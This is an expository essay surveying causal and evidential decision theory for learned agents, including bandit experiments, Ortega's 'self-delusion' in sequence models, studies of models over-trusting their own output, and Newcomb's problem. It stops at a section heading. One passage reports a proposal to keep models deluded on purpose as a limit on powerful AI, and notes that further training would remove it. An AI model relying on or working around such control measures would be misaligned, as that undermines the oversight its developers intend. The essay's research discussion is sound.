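This is a version of the bandit problem, in which a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payouts and has to balance trying them out against using the best one so far. Bareinboim and colleagues ran four standard algorithms on the casino, and none did better than tossing a coin. The algorithms correctly estimated the effect of playing each machine, but those effects are equal.

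*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) argues that when an agent learns by interacting directly with its environment, the conditional probabilities it estimates are also causal ones. This holds for the standard algorithms, because their choices don't depend on drink or lights. It wouldn't hold for a customer who followed their inclinations and learned from their own play, because those hidden factors would influence their choices. The standard algorithms' results also show that an agent can estimate the causal effects correctly and still miss a much better policy.

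### Intention as evidence, action as intervention

The remedy that Bareinboim and colleagues propose is to stop the player just before the machine is played, note which one they were going for, and ask which machine would be better for someone with that inclination. With x for the intended machine and a for the one finally played, the player should choose the a that maximises

E(Y_{X=a} | X = x)

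This is the expected payout if the player were to play a, given that they were about to play x. When a and x are the same, it is just the 0.15 that ordinary customers get. When they differ, the player can work it out by combining the two sets of data. Half of the customers whom the inspectors sent to machine 2 would have gone there anyway and won 15% of the time. For the average to be 0.30, the other half must have won with probability

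(0.30 − 0.5 × 0.15) / 0.5 = 0.45

Customers inclined towards machine 2 likewise win with probability 0.45 on machine 1. This subtraction works when there are two options, but with more than two, the player generally has to know the causal graph or run an experiment that randomises the machine separately for each intention.

The rule treats the intention as evidence and the action as an intervention. In the notation used for the hospital, it compares values of P(win | intention = x, do(machine = a)). The intention corresponds to Dawid's T*, the treatment the doctors had selected before anyone overrode them. Bareinboim and colleagues present the rule as counterfactual reasoning, but Dawid's complaint that data can't settle counterfactuals doesn't apply here, because someone can record an intention and then assign a different machine.

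They tested the idea with Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm that draws a plausible payout rate for each machine from its current beliefs and plays the machine with the higher draw. One modified version treated the intention as an extra observation. Another, which they call Causal Thompson Sampling, also started from the known results of following one's inclination and favoured whichever choice looked better. Each simulated player made 1,000 plays, and the researchers averaged over 1,000 repetitions. They measured regret, the total shortfall compared with a player who knows about the drink and the lights:

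| Method | Regret in the first casino | Regret in the second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Thompson sampling | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| Intention as an extra observation | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| Causal Thompson Sampling | 0.94 | 4.71 |

The first figure is about what one would expect, since the best policy wins 45% of plays and the standard algorithm 30%, a difference of 150 wins over 1,000 plays.

In the second casino, machine 1 looks better when customers follow their inclinations (a 0.40 chance of winning against 0.15), but machine 2 looks slightly better when inspectors assign the machines (0.375 against 0.35). Customers still do best by going against their inclinations, which raises their chance of winning from 0.40 to 0.60 if they are drawn to machine 1 and from 0.15 to 0.30 if they are drawn to machine 2.

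Most of the improvement in both casinos came from looking at the intention. The causal version's extra advantage was a faster start, because it didn't have to use plays to learn what happens to people who follow their inclinations. *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners* (Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim, 2017) further developed this way of combining observational and experimental data.

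An evidential agent can use the rule too. If it conditions on both its intention and the machine it plays, it estimates a win rate of 0.15 for staying and 0.45 for switching, provided that whatever makes it depart from its intention is unrelated to drink or the lights. If only sober players resist their first impulse, those who switch from machine 1 to machine 2 will win at a rate of 0.50, which overstates the 0.45 that the average player with that impulse would get by switching. The same weakness appeared in the tickle defence, where carriers of the gene were more likely to give in.

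Developers could give a learned agent access to its own intention, since simple classifiers can sometimes read a model's decision from its activations before it acts. But if they then train the agent on its winnings, its first impulse will probably move towards the better machine, and going against the new impulse would bring the win rate back down to 0.15. The 0.45 win rate applies only if impulses arise as they did when the data were collected.

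### Pearl's two views of an act

Pearl has long insisted that a decision maker shouldn't use its own act as evidence. *Causation and Decision Theory* (Pearl, 2021) lists absurd results of doing so, such as tampering with barometers to make storms less likely. Yet the casino rule, which Pearl helped devise, relies on evidence from the player's own inclination.

The two positions are compatible because the player's inclination exists before they decide. It is the same whichever machine they go on to play, so they can use it to compare the machines. The evidence from the final act, however, changes with the option under consideration. In the smoking lesion, using that evidence makes abstaining look like a way to avoid having the gene.

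In *Simpson's Paradox, Actions, Decisions, and Free Will*, Pearl draws the same behaviour in two ways in a causal diagram. An observer explaining the behaviour sees a "compelled act", a reaction with causes, and keeps the arrows that lead into it, while the person deciding sees a "free act" and leaves those arrows out. In a rhyme in the slides, Pearl warns against letting what an act reveals about its motives influence the decision to do it. The difference is one of perspective, so a psychologist can treat my smoking as a sign of the gene while I treat it as up to me.

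In the slides, Pearl treats the inside view of free will as an illusion that needs a computational explanation, and asks what produces it, what it is good for and whether the distortion is harmless. These are open design questions for an embedded agent, whose self-model predicts the act from its causes while its planner treats the act as free. In *A Deliberative Account of Causation*, Fernandes (2016) reverses the usual order of explanation by trying to account for causation and its direction in time through the evidence that deliberating agents have.

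### Choices as interventions

If the decision maker's act is an intervention, the evidential formula may not need replacing. Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), argue that much of the dispute between evidential and causal decision theorists comes from confusing conditioning on an event with conditioning on an action that brings the event about. Stern, in *Decision and Intervention* (2019), quotes their conclusion that the two sides share the same norms but disagree about the factual question of whether an intervention occurs when someone decides.

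For the smoking lesion, they would add a node for the decision to smoke, separate from smoking itself. The graph becomes

cancer ← gene → smoking ← decision

Under the causal Markov condition, a basic assumption of causal graphs, two variables are independent unless one causes the other, they share a cause, or they have a common effect that is already known. The decision and the gene meet none of these conditions, as long as the agent doesn't already know whether it will smoke. So P(cancer | decision) is 0.175 whether the agent decides to smoke or abstain, and an agent that maximises ordinary conditional expected utility will smoke.

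If smokers generally smoke because of the gene, an agent deciding whether to smoke may have no good reason to think it is intervening. According to Stern, interventionists can answer that a choice is genuine only if it is independent of the other causes in the model, and that the norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the agent should ignore the possibility that it isn't intervening.

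This answer works badly for machines. Schwarz points out in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* (2017) that earlier causes may fully determine what a robot does, which leaves no room in the graph for an independent intervention. Yet robots face decisions, and many people study decision theory because they want to build machines that decide well. Adding randomness doesn't help much, because a random electrical fluctuation that makes an arm move is an intervention in the technical sense, but the agent has no control over it.

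The independence also fails when the agent has evidence about the effects of its choice, which Stern calls exotic evidence. In one of Stern's examples, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Underweight babies do better when the cause is smoking than when it is a genetic condition. Given the low weight, a decision to smoke makes the genetic condition less likely, so conditioning on the decision favours smoking, although smoking does not cure the condition. Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016) also interprets causal decision theory in terms of interventions and extends the approach to exotic cases, including crystal balls. An accurate self-model is a kind of crystal ball, because through it the agent can already know that it will smoke. Learning that an intervention was responsible then makes the gene a less likely explanation.

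Uncertainty about the causal facts causes trouble even without an oracle. Schwarz works through a case in which the agent is evenly split between two hypotheses. On one, the decision to smoke and the cancer each have a 0.9 chance of occurring, and on the other each has a 0.1 chance. The decision and the cancer are independent on both. But deciding to smoke raises the agent's confidence in the first hypothesis to 0.9, and so its probability of cancer to

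0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Deciding to abstain lowers the probability to 0.18. The agent is certain that its decision has no effect on cancer, but it would still abstain if it conditioned on an intervention.

Stern earlier proposed calculating expected utility under each causal hypothesis, then weighting the results by the agent's confidence in each hypothesis before it chose. That solves the problem, but Schwarz replies that interventions then play no part in the solution, and that what remains is essentially the causal decision theory that the philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms defended in the early 1980s. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern instead suggests that if a choice is genuine, the chances beforehand don't favour any option. In Schwarz's example, the decision to smoke would then have a chance of 0.5 on both hypotheses, so it wouldn't be evidence for either.

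Stern admits that this view of choice may seem naive. It is clearly false of a learned policy, because an engineer can often read off the probability of each action. Schwarz's version looks more useful for such agents, since it only requires them to keep their prior opinion of the causal facts fixed while comparing options.

### An agent that knows the inputs to its decision

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that an evidential agent can get the causal answer without any notion of intervention. The idea generalises the tickle defence. Let Z stand for all the inputs to the decision. Once the agent conditions on Z, its action carries no further information about anything except the action's own effects. So for any hidden state, such as the gene,

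P(hidden state | action, Z) = P(hidden state | Z)

and therefore

P(outcome | action, Z) = P(outcome | do(action), Z)

This amounts to back-door adjustment, with the agent's own inputs as the variables to adjust for. The agent's beliefs must fit the independencies in the causal graph, and the agent must ask "what if I do this after receiving these inputs?" instead of "what if I do this?" It can then leave everything further upstream out of the calculation, including most of the workings of its own mind.

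Knowing the inputs is a more specific requirement than knowing a lot about oneself, because an additional fact can create a misleading correlation. In Stern's example, one gene on Muggsy's planet causes shortness and cancer, and another causes shortness and smoking. Muggsy knows he is short. If he doesn't smoke, he is less likely to have the smoking gene, so the cancer gene becomes a more likely explanation for his height. Conditioning therefore gives him a reason to take up smoking, even though he would dislike it. If he also knew whether he had the urge through which the smoking gene acts, the correlation between smoking and cancer would vanish.

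Some critics object that Christiano's argument assumes causal knowledge without saying so. The graphs A → B → C and A ← B ← C imply the same independencies, so an agent can't work out from its probabilities which one is right. Christiano replies that the graph also includes the agent's decision, and that decision → A → B → C and decision → A ← B ← C imply different beliefs about what a decision is evidence for. This is close to Dawid's treatment of the hospital, where adding a regime indicator gave two otherwise equivalent graphs different meanings. Critics also object that the agent must know which variables are its inputs, which is itself a causal fact. Defenders answer that no agent can decide anything without access to its inputs.

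That defence is weaker than it sounds, because a neural network may process all its inputs without being able to represent them all in the model it uses for planning. If part of Z is hidden from that model, the agent hasn't conditioned on everything, so it isn't justified in ignoring what its action reveals about the hidden part.

The opposite problem arises when the agent knows too much. If Z includes every input and the policy itself, and the policy isn't random, then Z determines the action. Every other action has probability zero, so conditioning on one again means dividing by zero. A causal agent can still evaluate these alternatives. Some defenders of conditioning suggest adding a little randomness to the action and then shrinking it to zero, and they doubt that the answer depends on the kind of randomness added. The cosmic ray example from MIRI's essay suggests that it can, if the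 agent can take the unusual action only by malfunctioning.

Christiano accepts that the two theories recommend different actions when other agents are copies of the decision maker or can reason accurately about it. In those cases, the action can be correlated with distant facts even given the agent's inputs. For ordinary problems, the argument seems mathematically correct. Its practical weakness is that the evidential agent must condition on the right things to choose correctly, whereas the causal agent in the smoking lesion can ignore its urge and still do so.

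### When the best option is to leave things alone

Vassend's objection to evidential theory doesn't involve hidden causes of the agent's choice, so conditioning on more inputs can't answer it. Suppose your computer freezes about once every three weeks. You know nothing about computers, so trying to fix it would probably make it worse. It's sensible to leave the computer alone because doing so won't change the probability that it works next week, while tinkering will lower it.

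Vassend shows that these claims conflict if an action's influence is a matter of conditional probability. In an evidential framework they become

P(works | leave alone) = P(works)

P(works | tinker) < P(works)

But P(works) has to be a weighted average of the two conditional probabilities, so one can equal P(works) while the other is below it only if all the weight is on leaving the computer alone. Vassend's proof requires only that some set of weights would make the agent's other probabilities consistent. The agent doesn't need to have opinions about what it will do.

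Causal theory has no such conflict, because leaving a system alone keeps its original distribution, while tinkering with it replaces that distribution with another. Vassend's formal example is a system that works when two parts, U and X, are in the same state. If U is equally likely to be in either state and X normally matches it 90% of the time, the system works with probability 0.9 when left alone. Forcing X into either state breaks its link with U and reduces that probability to 0.5. In the casino, by contrast, overriding customers' inclinations at random raised their chance of winning from 0.15 to 0.30.

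An evidentialist can give up the first claim and say that leaving the computer alone raises the probability that it works. If you think there is a one in four chance that you will tinker, and that tinkering would cut the probability from 2/3 to 1/3, your overall probability that the computer works is 7/12, or about 0.58. Leaving it alone raises this to 0.67, so you still make the right choice. Vassend objects that you can no longer set your overall probability to match how often the computer has worked in the past, because you first have to consider what you will do to it.

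Vassend also considers an evidentialist who puts the agent's action into the graph and defines the conditional probabilities to match the causal ones. This gives the right answer, but Vassend thinks it concedes the argument. If evidentialists may choose their conditional probabilities by causal reasoning, they can copy any causal verdict, and the two theories no longer differ. Some evidentialists would be happy with that, because they regard theirs as a theory of what to do with conditional probabilities, wherever those probabilities come from.

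The drawback Vassend identifies seems small for an agent with a self-model. If there is a one in four chance that the agent will tinker with the computer, 0.58 is the correct forecast, and 2/3 is correct only for a computer that nobody touches. The agent needs to remember that its past data came from an untouched computer, which is what a regime indicator would record.

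## A sequence model that acts on its own predictions: the prize-or-frog problem

A sequence model learns to predict the next item in a sequence, such as a word, a move or a sensor reading, and usually keeps no record of the regime its data came from. Developers turn it into an agent by letting it carry out the actions it predicts. In the casino and the smoking lesion, a hidden fact influenced what the agent was inclined to do. Here the hidden fact influenced an expert whose behaviour the model learned to imitate, but it does not influence the model. The model goes wrong when it treats its own action as if the expert had chosen it.

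*Shaking the foundations*, a 2021 paper by Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind, illustrates the problem with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model learns from many such episodes, which record the box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. The model then has to open a box itself.

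### Certain of the prize, whichever box it opens

Let θ be the number of the box with the prize and a the number of the box somebody opens. In the training episodes,

P(θ = 1) = P(θ = 2) = 1/2

P(a | θ) = 1 if a = θ, and 0 otherwise

P(prize | θ, a) = 1 if a = θ, and 0 otherwise

The model predicts the expert as well as anyone could. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the model infers that the prize is there and correctly predicts that the expert will find it.

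When the model acts, it samples from the same forecast, which amounts to tossing a coin. Suppose the coin picks box 1. If the model conditions on this, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

P(prize | a = 1) = 1

The same calculation for box 2 also gives 1. In this simplest form of self-delusion, the model is therefore certain of the prize whichever box it opens, although its real chance is 1/2.

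If the model treats its choice as an intervention, the expert's rule P(a | θ) no longer applies, because the expert didn't choose. The model replaces it with some probability q of picking box 1, which is the same wherever the prize is:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (q × 1/2) / (q × 1/2 + q × 1/2) = 1/2

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2

Once the model has also seen the contents of the box, o, its two possible posteriors are

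P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The likelihood of the action, P(a | θ), drops out. Without it, the model still learns from the result of its action, but not from the fact that it took the action.

In a single round, both versions of the model find the prize half the time, so the delusion's only effect is a false forecast. But the conditioning model gave probability zero to the frog being in box 1. If the frog turns out to be there, the model's posterior is zero divided by zero, and it has no belief to act on next. The intervening model infers that the prize is in box 2 and will open that box if it gets a second try.

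Dropping the term is only right for this causal graph. If opening a box made the prize appear in it, the model's choice would determine where the prize is, and its certainty would be correct. Conditioning and intervening also agree when the model observes θ, and they nearly agree when its observations reveal most of θ, which is one reason plain imitation often works. The delusion also depends on the model assuming that whoever opens a box knows where the prize is. Adding the hypothesis that the model is the chooser changes the analysis, as the section on universal learners explains.

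### Twenty pulls on a five-armed bandit

The second example in the 2021 paper has a less reliable expert and more rounds. A slot machine has five arms. The best one pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The model is given these probabilities but not which arm is best, and in every round it samples an action from its forecast of what the expert would do.

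Each pull changes the odds that the pulled arm is the best one, compared with any other given arm:

| Treatment of the pull | After a win | After a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | × 18 | × 2 |
| Intervening | × 3 | × 1/3 |

The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one as if it is not, and a loss is a third as likely on the best arm as on another. A conditioning model treats its own pull as evidence, as if the expert had made it, so pulling an arm and losing doubles the model's odds that the arm is best. If its first pull is arm 3 and it loses, its probability that arm 3 is best rises from 0.20 to 0.33. An intervening model updates only on the loss, so its probability falls to 0.08.

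Even without rewards, a conditioning model would end up certain about one arm, with a one in five chance for each. Sampling from its own forecasts and then conditioning on the samples is mathematically the same as secretly drawing an arm at random and imitating an expert who favours it. Rewards make the model more likely to settle on the best arm, but they have to outweigh the spurious evidence from its own samples.

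Ortega and colleagues published three runs of twenty rounds for each method. In the last ten rounds, the three conditioning runs pulled the best arm 0, 10 and 0 times, and the intervening runs pulled it 9, 8 and 8 times. These results fit the theory, but they are weak evidence on their own. If the methods were equally good and four of the six runs were going to find the best arm, there would be a one in five chance that all three intervening runs were among those four. The intervening runs were also a bit lucky, since even the expert pulls the best arm only six times in ten on average. The table of odds is a much better reason to expect the conditioning model to get stuck.

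### The Bayesian control rule

The remedy predates the prize-or-frog problem. In *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, Ortega and Braun (2009) considered a designer who has a good policy for each of several environments and wants a single agent that follows the right one as closely as possible, without knowing which environment it will face. Ordinary Bayesian updating over the possible environments is the best solution for a system that only predicts, but they argued that it fails for one that also acts, because it treats the system's own actions as evidence about the environment.

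They explained why with the example of a statistician who fits a model to data and then draws a simulated data point from it. She would never add this point to her data, since it only reflects what she already believes. Now suppose that the source of the data takes her simulated point as an input and returns a new, real observation. She needs the simulated point to interpret the observation, which depends on it, but the simulated point is still not evidence.

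The resulting Bayesian control rule keeps a probability for each environment m and updates it only on observations:

P(m | do(past actions), past observations) ∝ P(m) × Π P(observation | m, earlier history, action)

At every step, the agent draws an environment from this distribution and does what the policy for that environment would do.

Ortega and Braun tested the rule in two toy worlds. The right policy outputs a 1 with probability 0.9 in one world and 0.1 in the other, and the world returns a 1 with probability 0.6 or 0.4. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the conditioning agent sometimes settled on the wrong world, while the intervening agent always settled on the right one. This is much better evidence than three runs on a bandit, though the worlds are tiny. The intervening agent learns more slowly because each observation shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5, whereas an action would shift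 them by a factor of 9 if it counted as evidence.

*A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2010) also proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the agent's behaviour converges to that of the most suitable expert.

The rule is a general form of Thompson sampling, one of the algorithms that played in the casino. In 1933, Thompson proposed a way to compare two drugs without giving too many patients the worse one. If the evidence so far makes one drug better with probability P, a share P of the next patients should get it. Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, pointed out that sampling an action from one's forecast of the best policy, with past actions treated as interventions, does the same thing. So a method that most researchers had studied as a heuristic follows from a principle.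 However, for bandits with known prior probabilities and discounted rewards, an exact solution does better. The control rule is also designed to imitate the right expert, which is not quite the same as maximising expected reward.

Their intuitive argument for dropping the likelihood term is that an agent can't be surprised by its own choices and so can't learn from them. This is convincing for the box with the prize, but less so for a learned policy, because language models predict their own behaviour badly in the experiments described earlier. A model may well learn something about its own policy from what it just did, even if it learns nothing about the boxes, and dropping the likelihood of actions altogether discards that information.

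### Factual and counterfactual teaching

A trained network is a single function that takes a history and returns probabilities for the next item, so it contains no formula from which a programmer could remove P(a | θ). The way developers train the network determines whether those probabilities are conditional or interventional. *Shaking the foundations* proposes different training signals for observations and for actions.

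The network learns to predict observations through factual teaching. It predicts what it will see next, and the penalty is −log of the probability it gave to the observation the world then supplies.

The network learns to act through counterfactual teaching. It predicts what the expert would do and samples its own action from that prediction. The expert, who can see θ, then reveals what they would have done at that point. The penalty is the negative log of the probability the network assigned to the expert's action, but the episode continues from the network's action.

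Suppose the network gets two tries at the boxes. It opens one at random and finds a frog in half the episodes, so factual teaching brings its forecast of the prize to 1/2. After a frog, the expert always picks the other box, so counterfactual teaching makes the network switch. The network still conditions on its history in the ordinary way. But it chose the past actions in that history without seeing θ, so they carry no information about θ beyond what the observations already revealed. Conditioning then gives the interventional answer:

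P(next item | past actions, past observations) = P(next item | do(past actions), past observations)

In the terms used for the hospital, this training makes stability true.

An earlier imitation algorithm called DAgger also asks an expert to label the situations a student gets into. It was designed to help students that drift into states the expert never visited, which happens less as the student gets better at copying. Better copying doesn't solve the problem of hidden information, because a network that copies the expert's overall behaviour perfectly will still draw the wrong conclusion from opening a box.

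Counterfactual teaching needs an expert who is present during training, and many developers have only recordings. Suppose the expert in a recording opens box 1 and finds the prize, but the network samples box 2. The recording doesn't show what would happen next. Recordings that start with box 2 can't fill the gap, because they all come from episodes in which the prize was in box 2. A larger dataset wouldn't help, since the expert's knowledge shaped all of it. The hospital's analyst had the same difficulty when nobody had recorded severity. The developers have to assume something about what the expert knew, and in 2021 Ortega and colleagues considered it an open problem how to build such assumptions into this kind of training.

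### Asking for success

Developers sometimes turn a sequence model into an agent by conditioning on a goal. They tell the model that the episode ends well and ask which actions are likely. *Shaking the foundations* argues that this makes the same mistake one step earlier, because choosing the goal is also one of the system's actions, and conditioning on it gives false information about θ.

Take a delivery driver who can use a mountain pass or a valley road. The pass is open on half of all days. When it's open, the pass always gets the driver there on time, and when it's closed, it never does. The valley road is on time 60% of the time regardless. An expert driver who hears the weather report takes the pass when it's open and the valley road otherwise, and so is on time on 80% of days. From the expert's records,

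P(pass open | on time) = 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625

P(take the pass | on time) = 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625

A model that doesn't have the report, and conditions on being on time, will take the pass on 62.5% of days. It will arrive on time with probability 0.625 × 0.5 + 0.375 × 0.6, or about 0.54. Always taking the valley road would give 0.60. Conditioning on being on time raises the probability the model assigns to the pass being open, but doesn't affect the snow.

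### Which events are the agent's own actions?

All of these remedies assume that the system knows which items in its history are its own actions. Decision theory and control theory also take the distinction between actions and observations for granted. *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* (Ortega, 2015) asks how an agent could make this distinction. It leaves open what criterion the agent should use, whether it has to learn that criterion as it learns other hypotheses, and whether it gains anything from making the distinction at all.

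One of his examples shows at least that mislabelling an event changes what an agent learns. A visitor from another planet doesn't know whether the weather moves the barometer or the barometer controls the weather, and gives each hypothesis a probability of 1/2. In the example, low readings usually go with sunshine (unlike on a real barometer). If the visitor observes a low reading and then rain, both hypotheses stay at 1/2, because they predict the same correlations. If the visitor pushes the reading down and then sees rain, the probability that the weather moves the barometer rises to 2/3. A visitor who forgot having touched the barometer would treat the low reading as an observation and leave both hypotheses at 1/2.

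Animals seem to have a mechanism for this. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to the sensory system, which can then discount the sensations that the movement causes. Neuroscientists have suggested that this is why people can't tickle themselves.

Chat models have something similar in the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. In principle, a network could use these markers to treat the same word as an observation in one place and as an intervention in another, but it would have to learn many more cases. With two possible words per position, there are 8 histories of length three, but 64 if each word can be either observed or self-generated. The markers can also be wrong. A user or developer can write text into the model's turn, and a file the model wrote yesterday may come back today as if it were outside information. If the person who wrote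 into the model's turn knew the hidden fact, treating the text as the model's own action would discard evidence.

### Further training on the model's own behaviour

A simpler remedy is to let the model act, record what happens and train it on the results. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested this on a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches have the same correct setting in every game, while the correct settings of the other five change. The experts in the training data knew the full code. A small model trained on their games learned the ten fixed settings, but also learned that whoever flips one of the five changing switches gets it right.

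The researchers then trained the model further on games it had played itself, with failed attempts labelled as failures. Their measure of delusion, which compares the model's predictions of success with the true chances, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its rate of opening the lock hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. That is roughly what one would expect, since the model still had no information about the last five settings and had only stopped predicting as if it did.

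This works for the same reason as factual teaching and doesn't need an expert, but the world has to supply real outcomes. If a language model's own text goes back into its training data with nothing to mark the wrong guesses, retraining will only confirm the model's delusions, according to the 2021 paper.

Douglas and colleagues also describe a related error in which the hidden fact is who is playing. In a game of three rounds, the player picks diamonds or hearts each time. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with hearts wins half the time, and everything else loses. A model trained on random players and conditioned on winning starts with diamonds only a third of the time, because random players who start that way usually pick hearts later and lose. But after a first diamond, the model always picks two more and wins. Training it repeatedly on its own winning games raises the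 probability of starting with diamonds from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, approaching certainty.

Developers already train most AI assistants on the assistants' own output, so these results suggest that assistants should be less prone to self-delusion than models trained only to predict text. But the experiments used small models and artificial games. Douglas and colleagues also raise the possibility of deliberately leaving such errors in place to limit what powerful models can do. This safety measure seems fragile, because ordinary further training would remove the limit. Until then, the agent would also be confidently wrong about its own situation.

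### Do language models over-trust their own output?

The 2021 paper opens with an invented chat in which a restaurant's AI guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu, and keeps returning to that guess although the customer says the menu has tacos instead. People who write about a menu have usually read it, so a sentence about the menu in the training text is evidence of what is on it, but the model's own guess is not.

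A convincing test for this would have to show the model becoming more confident after it guesses a fact it can't see. If the model can see the fact, or if someone else wrote the guess, a change in behaviour may show only that the model is sensitive to its context.

By this standard, the most recent experiment shows sensitivity to context. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid with a key and a locked door. They interrupted its reasoning, added a sentence asserting that its second-favourite move was correct, and made it choose at once. The model always switched when it had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 0.7, and it still switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed its choice in only 9.6% of cases. However, the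 model could see the whole grid, so no hidden fact was involved. The researchers rather than the model wrote the added sentence, and the model had no chance to reconsider. The experiment still shows that text in a model's reasoning can override information in its prompt, which would make self-delusion more harmful where it occurs.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how errors in a longer history affect a model's later answers. Models kept a running total of numbers from a list they could see throughout. The researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with versions containing a chosen share of mistakes, then measured accuracy on turn 100. They counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Models made more new mistakes when the history contained more mistakes, and this was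 still true of models with over 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

This too is mainly sensitivity to context, since the models had all the information they needed. One could argue that the hidden fact is the competence of whoever wrote the transcript, as in the card game. A model that predicts text would then be right to predict more errors from a writer who has made many. Sinha and colleagues mention a drift towards an error-prone personality as a possible explanation, but their experiment doesn't isolate it.

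Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own turn. The mistake could be as simple as 1 + 1 = 3. Fourteen open models without reasoning training often corrected the mistake in the user's message but not in their own turn. On average, they reached the right answer 64.5% less often when the mistake was in their own turn. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake closed 89.3% of this gap.

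This looks more like a habit from training than a false belief about a hidden fact, since the models evidently knew the answer. Tsui found that typical training examples for models without reasoning contain almost no corrections, and that further training on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced the gap by 76%. The effect was much smaller for mistakes the models had really made. When Tsui moved those mistakes into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

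Tsui's result bears more directly on Ortega's question about telling actions from observations. In two small models, Tsui found a direction in the internal activations that separates text in the model's turn from text in the user's. Shifting activations along this direction could make the models correct themselves. So these models represent something like the distinction between actions and observations, but in them it reduces checking of their own text, when it would be more useful for deciding what counts as evidence. Tsui describes the direction as tracking conversational role rather than authorship, because the text's position changed along with its label.

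The closest match to self-delusion comes from Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked models which of two latitudes was right for a given city, a fact the models were often unsure of, and then asked again, either showing the model its first answer or hiding it. In Gemma 3 12B, seeing that answer raised confidence in it by about 0.21, although the model had learned nothing new. With the answer hidden and no advice given, its confidence was almost exactly what it should have been. Across all conditions, including those where a fictitious second model gave advice, showing the first answer cut changes of mind from 32.5% to 13.1%.

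Blind copying doesn't explain this. In a control task, the models had to pick the even number from a pair, and the researchers sometimes replaced a model's first answer with the wrong one. The model then changed the answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was left in place. That is reassuring about easy questions, but a model that can work out the answer doesn't need to treat its first attempt as evidence, whereas the restaurant's AI was guessing.

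The model also does not simply give its own answers more weight than everyone else's, because when its answer was hidden, it reacted to a disagreeing adviser about two and a half times as strongly as Bayes' rule warrants. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the extra confidence in visible answers to a drive for consistency with earlier commitments, which could raise confidence without any inference about the city. Telling the model that its first answer had been chosen by a coin toss would help test whether it was treating that answer as evidence. If it was, the extra confidence should disappear, but if the cause was a drive for consistency, the extra confidence would probably remain.

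## Newcomb's problem for an agent whose policy was learned

In Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb, a predictor forecasts what the agent will do and uses the forecast to decide what to put in one of the boxes. The agent's choice is therefore evidence about what is inside, unlike the model's choice in the prize-or-frog problem.

The agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and otherwise left that box empty. Nothing the agent does now will change the contents of either box.

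An agent that conditions on its action calculates

E(payoff | one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

E(payoff | both boxes) = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

An agent that treats its action as an intervention keeps whatever probability p it already gave to the million being there:

E(payoff | do(one box)) = p × $1,000,000

E(payoff | do(both boxes)) = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

So evidential decision theory favours one box by a wide margin, and causal decision theory favours two by exactly $1,000, whatever p is. The theories disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calculates that conditioning favours one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

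### The case for one box and the case for two

The main argument for taking one box, which philosophers call the "why ain'cha rich?" argument, is that one-boxers get rich. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, quotes a version in which a psychologist has made the offer to 200 people. Half of them took the extra $1,000, and the psychologist was wrong about only one person. An agent with no reason to think it is exceptional should expect to do about as well as others who made the same choice.

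The main argument for taking both boxes is that every one-boxer could have had $1,000 more. Nozick imagined a friend who can see inside the opaque box. Whether it is full or empty, the friend will hope that you take both. Two-boxers can add that they end up poorer than one-boxers only because the predictor had already left the opaque box empty for most of them.

Neal discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher John Pollock that shows where causal and evidential theory disagree. Suppose the predictor relies on a gene that inclines people to take one box or both, and you can take a test for it. Once you have the result, you know what is in the opaque box, and most people on both sides would then take both boxes. Pollock argues that if you would take both after either result, you should take both without the test. Arif Ahmed, a defender of evidential theory, replies that these are different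 problems, because your choice is evidence of what is in the opaque box only if you haven't taken the test. Assuming that this difference can't matter amounts to assuming that causal theory is right.

I find no argument in this exchange that should move a committed opponent.

The question is easier to analyze for a learned policy, because the action and the forecast both depend on a definite object, the policy.

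### A node for the policy

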